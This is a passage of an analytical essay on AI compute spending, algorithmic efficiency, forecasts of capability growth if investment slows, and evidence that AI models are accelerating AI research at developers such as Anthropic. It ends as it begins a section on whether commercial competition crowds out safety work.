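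V3 did take relatively little compute to train. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵, or three to 15 times as many. Over seven months, efficiency improves 1.9-fold if it triples every year and 3.8-fold if it increases tenfold every year. V3 was roughly on the faster of these trends if GPT-4o's compute was near the bottom of Epoch's range, and considerably ahead of both if it was near the top.

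Followers can also save money by reading about methods that worked and skipping many of the experiments that make up most of a leader's budget. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, lowers their costs too. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax took over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose, and DeepSeek took a smaller number. DeepSeek was not unusually efficient across all its models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft, whose language models were mostly small.

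DeepSeek showed that a developer can catch up cheaply, which hurts companies that hope to charge high prices for last year's models. But it did not show that a developer could have made the original advances on the same budget. OpenAI and others had already paid to find out that such models were possible, and DeepSeek itself relied on thousands of expensive chips.

Capital spending rose anyway, by about two thirds in 2025 at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Some of this growth was already planned, since Microsoft and Meta had announced large increases earlier in January. But cheaper methods also gave the companies reasons to keep buying chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so richer companies could use them too. If a method makes everyone's chips ten times as productive, a company with 100 times as many chips as its rivals is still far ahead and can train a better model than before.

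Lower costs can also raise total demand. If the cost of answering a question falls by 90% and people ask 20 times as many, spending on computing doubles. Satya Nadella made this argument on the day of the sell-off. He called the effect the "Jevons paradox", after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The 30% rise in the rental price of AI chips in early 2026 is consistent with Nadella's view, although it does not show whether the extra use was profitable.

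### Spending and capability in late 2026

By November 2026, the best models were far ahead of those that had worried investors in early 2025. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its Capabilities Index, above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The published index uses a different scale from the paper by Ho and colleagues that introduced the method.

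Over the same period, the hyperscalers' capex rose by about 70% a year, and the leading developers' computing bills rose much faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

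These trends are consistent with spending having produced progress, but they don't show how much of the progress it produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that tenfold more training compute is associated with about 15 more points on the index. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would correspond to compute multiplied by efficiency growing about 8.6-fold a year. Compute could have grown fivefold and efficiency 1.7-fold, or each could have grown about threefold. The index measures only their combined effect, and developers have published too little about their recent training runs for outsiders to separate the two. The 15-point estimate may also overstate the effect of compute, because larger models have usually been newer and used better methods.

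Timing is another problem. A data centre paid for in 2026 may not open until 2027 or later, which means much of the capex in 2026 cannot have helped to train that year's models. AI models have also begun to do some of the research, a cause of progress that did not exist on this scale in 2023.

Comparing companies with each other avoids some of these difficulties, because they work at the same time and can read the same published research. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, yet in November 2026 its best model was level with OpenAI's. Although Anthropic's spending had nearly caught up by then, the comparison suggests that, among developers who can each spend billions of dollars, having twice as much compute for a year or two is not enough to secure a lead.

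## 2025 to 2026: forecasts of AI progress if spending slows

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI after years on a smaller budget, but the world's AI computing capacity was growing about threefold a year at the time. Capital spending has risen steadily since 2023, so nobody has yet seen how the best AI models would progress if compute growth slowed for every developer at once. Researchers have to estimate this using models of how capability depends on compute.

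### From compute growth to longer time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues offer the most explicit of these models. It treats the 50% time horizon, Y, as some function F of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. A further equation covers how quickly researchers find better methods:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. E is experimental compute, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and each further 10% gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last. If E is fixed, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage every year. A can grow at a steady rate only if E grows too, and its growth rate then settles at λ/β times that of E. Compute has been growing so fast that this settling takes only months. Economists use the same equation for new ideas in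 a whole economy.

Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. If developers also keep splitting their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Growth is measured here on a logarithmic scale, so halving fourfold yearly growth gives twofold yearly growth. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. If compute stops growing, the horizon's percentage growth gradually falls towards zero.

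The forecasts depend most on the assumption that only experimental compute produces better methods. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that included human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human staff hardly changes the result. AI systems that do research could matter far more. If they improved methods fast enough to sustain their own progress without more chips, efficiency would keep rising after compute growth slowed. The model assumes this doesn't happen, so its forecasts would stop holding if it did.

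*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace at any given level of capability. A developer with a fixed number of chips would therefore keep making progress. Its progress would even speed up, because the paper also assumes that research gets easier as models become more capable.

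The steady doubling of horizons from 2019 to 2025 fits Whitfill and colleagues' account better. Compute grew enormously in those years, so under a square-root rule the doubling time should have kept shrinking unless research was also getting harder. But *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a later period, starting when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the older trend is not enough to predict what happens then.

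### One-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing small and large models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single straight line explained 91% of the remaining variation.

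The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had less text per parameter than the smaller ones. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share explained to 95%. The paper's estimate of γ is about 0.454, so ten times the training compute, with unchanged methods, lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold.

The forecast starts from OpenAI's R&D compute since 2018, reconstructed from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years up to 2030, it uses OpenAI's spending projections, published by The Information, and assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at their past rate. Compute on this path grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

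| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after 2028. The last row comes from a version in which γ falls as compute grows. That version fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than the straight line does, so the shorter delays may be too optimistic. The difference between two and seven years shows how much the dates depend on a slight curve in 30 data points.

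### Horizons measured in 2026

The forecast started from a doubling time of about seven months, and horizons have since grown much faster. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that looked out of date within two months. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, a little more than the long-run trend implied. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for the version Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that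 were hard enough.

Kinniment and colleagues published results on longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If it had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, the best models would have reached 40 hours around the start of 2028, more than a year later than they did.

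This is hard to reconcile with the model's main equation, as well as its dates. Under that equation, horizons can grow twice as fast only if compute also grows twice as fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and expected roughly the same in 2026, so compute growth did not double. Unless the measurements are misleading, something else must have improved, perhaps the training of reasoning models or AI's help with research.

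METR's investigation of Anthropic points towards the second. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a different analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because the economists count other inputs besides training compute. But if METR is right about the cause, the assumption that only experimental compute matters has already begun to fail at Anthropic.

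The forecast dates also apply only to the kind of task METR uses. In October 2026, agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours on the company's own work, while the best models had reached a week on METR's tasks. Naam's estimates at 80% reliability are lower still, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Even if models can do one-month tasks on METR's scale well before 2033, they may be much further from doing a month of work in a real job.

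### Three years of flat spending

Slower growth in spending doesn't necessarily slow growth in compute by the same amount, because companies keep most of the chips they bought in earlier years and newer chips perform better for the same money. Epoch AI estimates this improvement at about 30% a year.

If a stock of AI compute triples in a year, from 1 unit to 3, companies have added 2 units. If they spend the same amount the next year on chips that provide 30% more compute per dollar, they add 2.6 units, and the stock grows to 5.6. The table continues this calculation for three years and uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule to convert compute growth into horizon growth. It assumes that horizons doubled every seven months while the stock was tripling.

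| | Compute added | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock | Horizon growth, compared with before | Doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year just ended | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3-fold | 100% | 7 months |
| First flat year | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.9-fold | 57% | 12 months |
| Second flat year | 3.4 | 9.0 | 1.6-fold | 43% | 16 months |
| Third flat year | 4.4 | 13.4 | 1.5-fold | 36% | 19 months |

If spending stayed flat, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 200 hours in three years, compared with about 1,400 if the stock had kept tripling. Those three years of flat spending would bring as much progress as 16 months at the earlier pace.

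These figures are illustrative. They assume no chips wear out, R&D keeps the same share of the stock, and new compute affects models immediately. They also depend on the starting pace. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months before spending went flat, the doubling times would be roughly 6, 8 and 10 months, which is close to the pace of 2019 to 2025.

Under the square-root rule from *Agreements Have a Clock*, flat spending would not slow progress compared with today. By the end of the third year, compute would be about 4.5 times its starting level, and progress at a given level of capability would be about 2.1 times as fast. If compute kept tripling each year, progress would be 5.2 times as fast. The two rules therefore differ on whether flat spending would make AI improve more slowly than it does now, or only more slowly than it would if compute kept tripling.

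Flat spending is a realistic case to consider, since the analysts' consensus already has the hyperscalers' capital spending levelling off from 2027.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

The example assumes that frontier developers keep the same share of the world's compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing theirs. Because they used only 15% to 20% of working capacity at the end of 2025, they can grow faster than the industry for a while by outbidding other users or taking a larger share of new supply. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

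Epoch AI illustrates how long this can last with a simple example, in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If Google, Meta and xAI expand in the same way, the two companies can't keep increasing their share at this rate for as long.

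The period is much shorter in the flat-spending example. If the world's stock grew only 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, two companies that kept quadrupling would hold 43% of it after one year and would need more than the entire stock before the end of the second. A slowdown in the industry's spending might therefore have little effect on the best models for about a year and then affect them quite suddenly.

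Once the leading AI developers use most of the available computing power, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's total. Epoch AI calculates that companies would then have to more than double capital spending every year to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute, even with better chips. If compute per dollar improved by 30% a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1), from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop if compute growth slows, since developers could still train new models and find better methods with the compute they had.

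Users outside the frontier companies also pay for much of the world's AI computing. Meta, for example, would not readily give up the chips it uses to select advertisements, so the practical limit is probably well below 80%.

### Lead times, power and memory

Companies with plenty of money may still have to wait for what they want to buy. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI estimates how long it takes to obtain compute on different scales:

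| What the developer needs | Size of its investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
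| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in scale. Epoch AI argues that this slows investment as well as construction. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are uncertain. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. Longer lead times delay that evidence. When Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

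So far the companies have been less patient than this argument assumes. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and the hyperscalers raised their budgets before most of the previous year's data centres could have shown a return. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one or two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the extra wait per tenfold increase may be only a few months. The argument may still apply later, because the companies have only recently begun to depend on outside investors, who are more likely to ask for results first.

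Power plants and chip factories are harder to build quickly. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI did not expect Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which needs more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready until late 2029 or 2030. By January 2026, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

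An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a factory has to join in a single package with very dense wiring. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the supply of memory and packaging, rather than of processors, limited how many AI chips companies could make. When supply can't grow quickly, extra spending mostly raises prices, and component prices did rise in 2026. If spending fell, memory would probably get cheaper, so the amount of compute companies bought would fall by less than their spending.

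### What a crash would do

A fall in share prices affects AI models only if companies respond by buying fewer chips or hiring fewer researchers. Neither Amazon nor Alphabet cut its 2026 spending plans during the autumn's fall in AI stocks.

One argument for a large slowdown is that AI progress depends on growing investment. A reader commenting on an essay by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that rising investment pays for more compute and attracts more people to the field, and that a crash would interrupt both. The reader contrasted AI developers, which spend whatever they can raise, with Apple, which held over $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it. A crash then would have done little harm to the iPhone's technology. Lower AI investment could also lead to less impressive models, which could reduce investment further.

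Todd agreed that AI progress would slow a lot if investment fell and stayed low. But the hyperscalers' ordinary businesses bring in money even in downturns, so their investment need not fall as far as their share prices. Past spending has also determined much of the next few years' growth in compute, and cuts made now might not take effect for a couple of years, by which time better models could have brought investors back. These arguments persuaded the reader that a downward spiral was less likely. Todd conceded that the first argument had weakened, because the hyperscalers now borrow more and spend a larger proportion of their revenue on data centres.

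The earlier example gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If spending halved at once and stayed there while chips kept improving by 30% a year, the stock of compute would still grow by 43%, 39% and 37% in the next three years. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, horizons would grow at about 30% of their former rate, so a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to around two years.

A slowdown in spending could hit individual developers much harder than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was slightly larger than its revenue. If investors stopped covering that loss, the company would have to cut its costs by about half. It can reduce training and experiments without immediately losing customers, so the compute used to develop new models could shrink even while the world's total stock of compute was growing.

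If a company gave up chips, some would go to competitors. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that companies with enough cash and conviction could buy compute for "cents on the dollar" after a crash, and might even speed up their own research. Google and Meta are the obvious candidates, since both make large profits from advertising and Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta. Developers that rent compute would not get the full benefit of lower prices, because contracts like Anthropic's oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Transformer thinks a crash would probably delay the most advanced AI overall, because the loss of more cautious investors would outweigh the benefit of cheaper compute.

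The railway and internet booms left useful infrastructure behind. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies bubbles, told Transformer that Britain used nearly all the railway lines it built in the mania of the 1840s, even though they were terrible investments. In the 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Several went bankrupt, but the cables were still there when traffic grew enough to need them.

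AI chips become outdated too quickly to be left idle until demand grows. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would help newcomers much, because the large companies could still afford the latest ones. Cheap old chips would still be useful for experiments, so they could soften the first two or three years of a slump, after which someone would have to buy new ones.

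The buildings and power lines last longer than the chips. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that data centres full of graphics chips would be hard to reuse for ordinary computing, partly because many are far from users. Distance matters less for AI. A Transformer reader pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about half a second to begin an answer. A company that still wanted to train or run models could install new chips at such a site and avoid much of the wait for construction and power.

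A crash might also hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed because its policy favours using AI in factories, logistics and public services over building frontier models for their own sake. Chinese developers would still be hurt somewhat if American companies published less and released fewer strong models to learn from.

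The length of the slump would matter at least as much as its depth. If investment recovered within a year, data centres already under construction would provide much of the missing computing capacity. But if a longer slump led chip makers to cancel new factories, the chip shortage could outlast it, because factories ordered after investment recovered would take four or five years to open.

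## 2026: AI models begin to speed up the research the money pays for

Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts leave out research done by AI models, which became much more common in 2026. Previously, developers used their chips for training and experiments, and paid people to design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. They can now use some of the chips to run AI agents that do part of this work, so spending on compute also pays for research labour.

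OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share may have started near zero. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code does not mean research is eight times as fast. METR (2026) reasoned in July that engineers would have produced even more code if extra code had been both very quick to write and very valuable. So perhaps AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but researchers gain little from more code because other work holds them up. Or perhaps AI speeds up coding much less, and extra code is worth a lot. The amount of code alone does not show which is true.

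### When better models produce still better models

Cunningham and colleagues examine when this could become a self-sustaining acceleration. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find the next methods sooner. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the loop's strength.

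A shorter loop runs alongside it, because existing methods affect how hard the next ones are to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new gains get harder to find, and the strength of this loop is well below one. Without more staff or chips, progress in efficiency keeps accelerating only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one.

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into a single product that is easier to estimate:

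k × m × n > 1

- k is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. They set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- n is the number of points that a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by 1%. Their estimate of 15 points for a tenfold increase works out at 0.065.
- m is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point. It is the hardest to measure.

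With these values, m has to exceed about 15 (1 ÷ 0.065). Two versions of Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Suppose a developer hires people and buys chips so that its research effort is permanently 10% higher. Efficiency ends up 10% higher than it would have been, and models score 0.65 points more. If each point adds 9% to research effort, AI contributes another 5.9%, which raises efficiency again. The table follows this through, ignoring compounding:

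| Research gain per point | First round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round | Eventual gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 9% | 10% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 24% |
| 14% | 10% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 111% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 22% | No limit |

Even at 9% per point, well below the threshold, an extra dollar of research eventually buys 2.4 times as much efficiency as it would without AI's help. Close to the threshold, small differences in the estimate change that multiple enormously. Each round takes time, since researchers have to find the new methods and train a model with them.

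### An estimate of 9%

The 9% comes from a rough calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do as well without AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers that very unlikely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.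 Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs chips as well as people.

But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop may already be strong enough. If efficiency grows only 2.1-fold, as in Gundlach and colleagues' revised estimate, the threshold rises to about 23%. The calculation helps show what researchers need to measure, but it is weak evidence about whether developers have reached the threshold.

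An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, but however efficient it becomes, the total can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than others.

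### The loop through revenue

Better models also lead to further improvements by bringing in more revenue, which developers spend on chips for larger training runs and more experiments. This feedback loop adds to the one from better methods, so together they can pass the threshold even if neither would alone.

Nobody has measured how much more compute each extra point on the index lets a developer buy. If it is 4%, the loop through larger training runs has a strength of 0.26 (4 × 0.065). Extra experiments and agents add another 0.17 if computing accounts for two thirds of research effort. The loop through better methods has a strength of 0.59 at 9% per point, which brings the total to 1.02.

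The economic loop is slower because the developer has to win customers, collect the money and then wait for chips and data centres. By contrast, researchers can use a better training method in the next run and a new model as soon as it is ready. Construction is also easier to block than research, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

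Within individual companies, the loop is working. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. It is unclear how much of this growth came from better models, because customers were also still adopting existing ones. Sales can also lag behind capability, as OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn showed. Investors have paid for much of the developers' computing, so the loop has depended on their expectations as well as on customers.

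The loop looks weak across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. One developer can spend its extra revenue on chips without much affecting chip prices, but prices would rise if all developers did the same.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

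The best direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

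METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from test scores was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

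METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Interviews with staff were consistent with AI doubling the pace. Staff described AI mostly as an assistant that had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees put their own speed-up as high as 12-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these polls very little weight, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster.

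The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and there was a similar jump before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Another change in training methods could have had a similar effect in 2025. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

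Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR is considerably more credible because it works for no fee and has seen the data, but readers still have to trust its judgement on the cause.

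A doubling of the pace does not mean that Anthropic has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because the company kept adding staff and chips throughout. In the earlier example, a gain of 9% per point would eventually make efficiency grow 2.4 times as fast as it would from added staff and chips alone, even though the loop was still below one. In that case, progress would slow again if Anthropic stopped expanding.

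### Choosing which experiments to run

Writing code faster helps less if a researcher runs the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose good experiments. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test chooses each experiment and interprets the result, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

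Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The experts worked with the same coding agent and budget but had no AI help in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. If this carried over to real research at a frontier developer, each dollar of experimental compute would achieve more than twice as much with the model in charge.

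The models' final scores have risen less dramatically, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months without accelerating. Once a model beats the best expert, its compute multiplier depends on how soon it reached the expert's score, not on how far it surpassed it. Recent models have improved mostly by getting good results sooner. The saving is also in time on one chip, so it does not show that a developer could manage with half as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear feedback and gave the models the problem to solve, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems are worth solving.

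*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found weaker evidence of good judgement. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. Another agent attempted all of them, and AI auditors rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' top choice more often than random picks did, but the study could not show that they were better than taking the first experiment each model had proposed. The models proposed many worthwhile experiments but showed little proven ability to tell which was best, which is a serious weakness when each experiment costs millions of dollars.

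### Whether a shortage of experiments will hold AI back

If AI makes research labour abundant, progress may be limited by the compute available for experiments. How much depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, extra labour is of limited use without more compute, just as extra cooks are of limited use without more ovens. If it is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute.

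The next table shows a simple case in which labour and experimental compute start out equally important. AI then multiplies the labour while the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | Research output with 100 times the labour | Gain from 10% more experimental compute, with 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 9% |
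| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 5% |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | 2% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double research output, and progress depends almost entirely on buying more chips for experiments. An extra dollar spent on those chips would be worth more than before, and a slowdown in capital spending would delay progress nearly as much as Whitfill and colleagues forecast. If the elasticity is 2, a developer could keep speeding up research with the chips it has, and would gain more from running extra agents than from running extra experiments. Capital spending would still matter because agents need chips too, but a developer short of money could move chips between experiments and agents.

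Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI developers changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Their results were inconclusive. The data were poor, and it is unclear whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. If small tests remain informative, researchers can do a great deal with a fixed number of chips. If only tests near full scale are reliable, experiments get more expensive with each generation of models, and even clever researchers have to wait for chips.

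*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists expensive experiments, diminishing returns and the time it takes to retrain models as possible obstacles to much faster progress, but treats none of them as decisive. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that experimental compute, training compute, data or a lack of new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted this part of the analysis. Anthropic's compute is also growing several-fold a year, so METR's finding is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

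Firmer evidence shows that spending on agents can have diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test from July 2026 in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model on which programmers compete. The agent found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. This was one small task, and models have improved since, but a developer with another $10,000 to spend on it would have done better to hire a person.

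## 2016 to 2026: whether commercial competition crowds out safety work

Developers buy chips and run agents to improve their models sooner. Safety work needs some of the same chips and researchers, and it often takes up time before a release. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, and finding ways to keep AI systems under human control. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The usual argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

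1. The developer that is first to build a much better model earns far more than those that follow.
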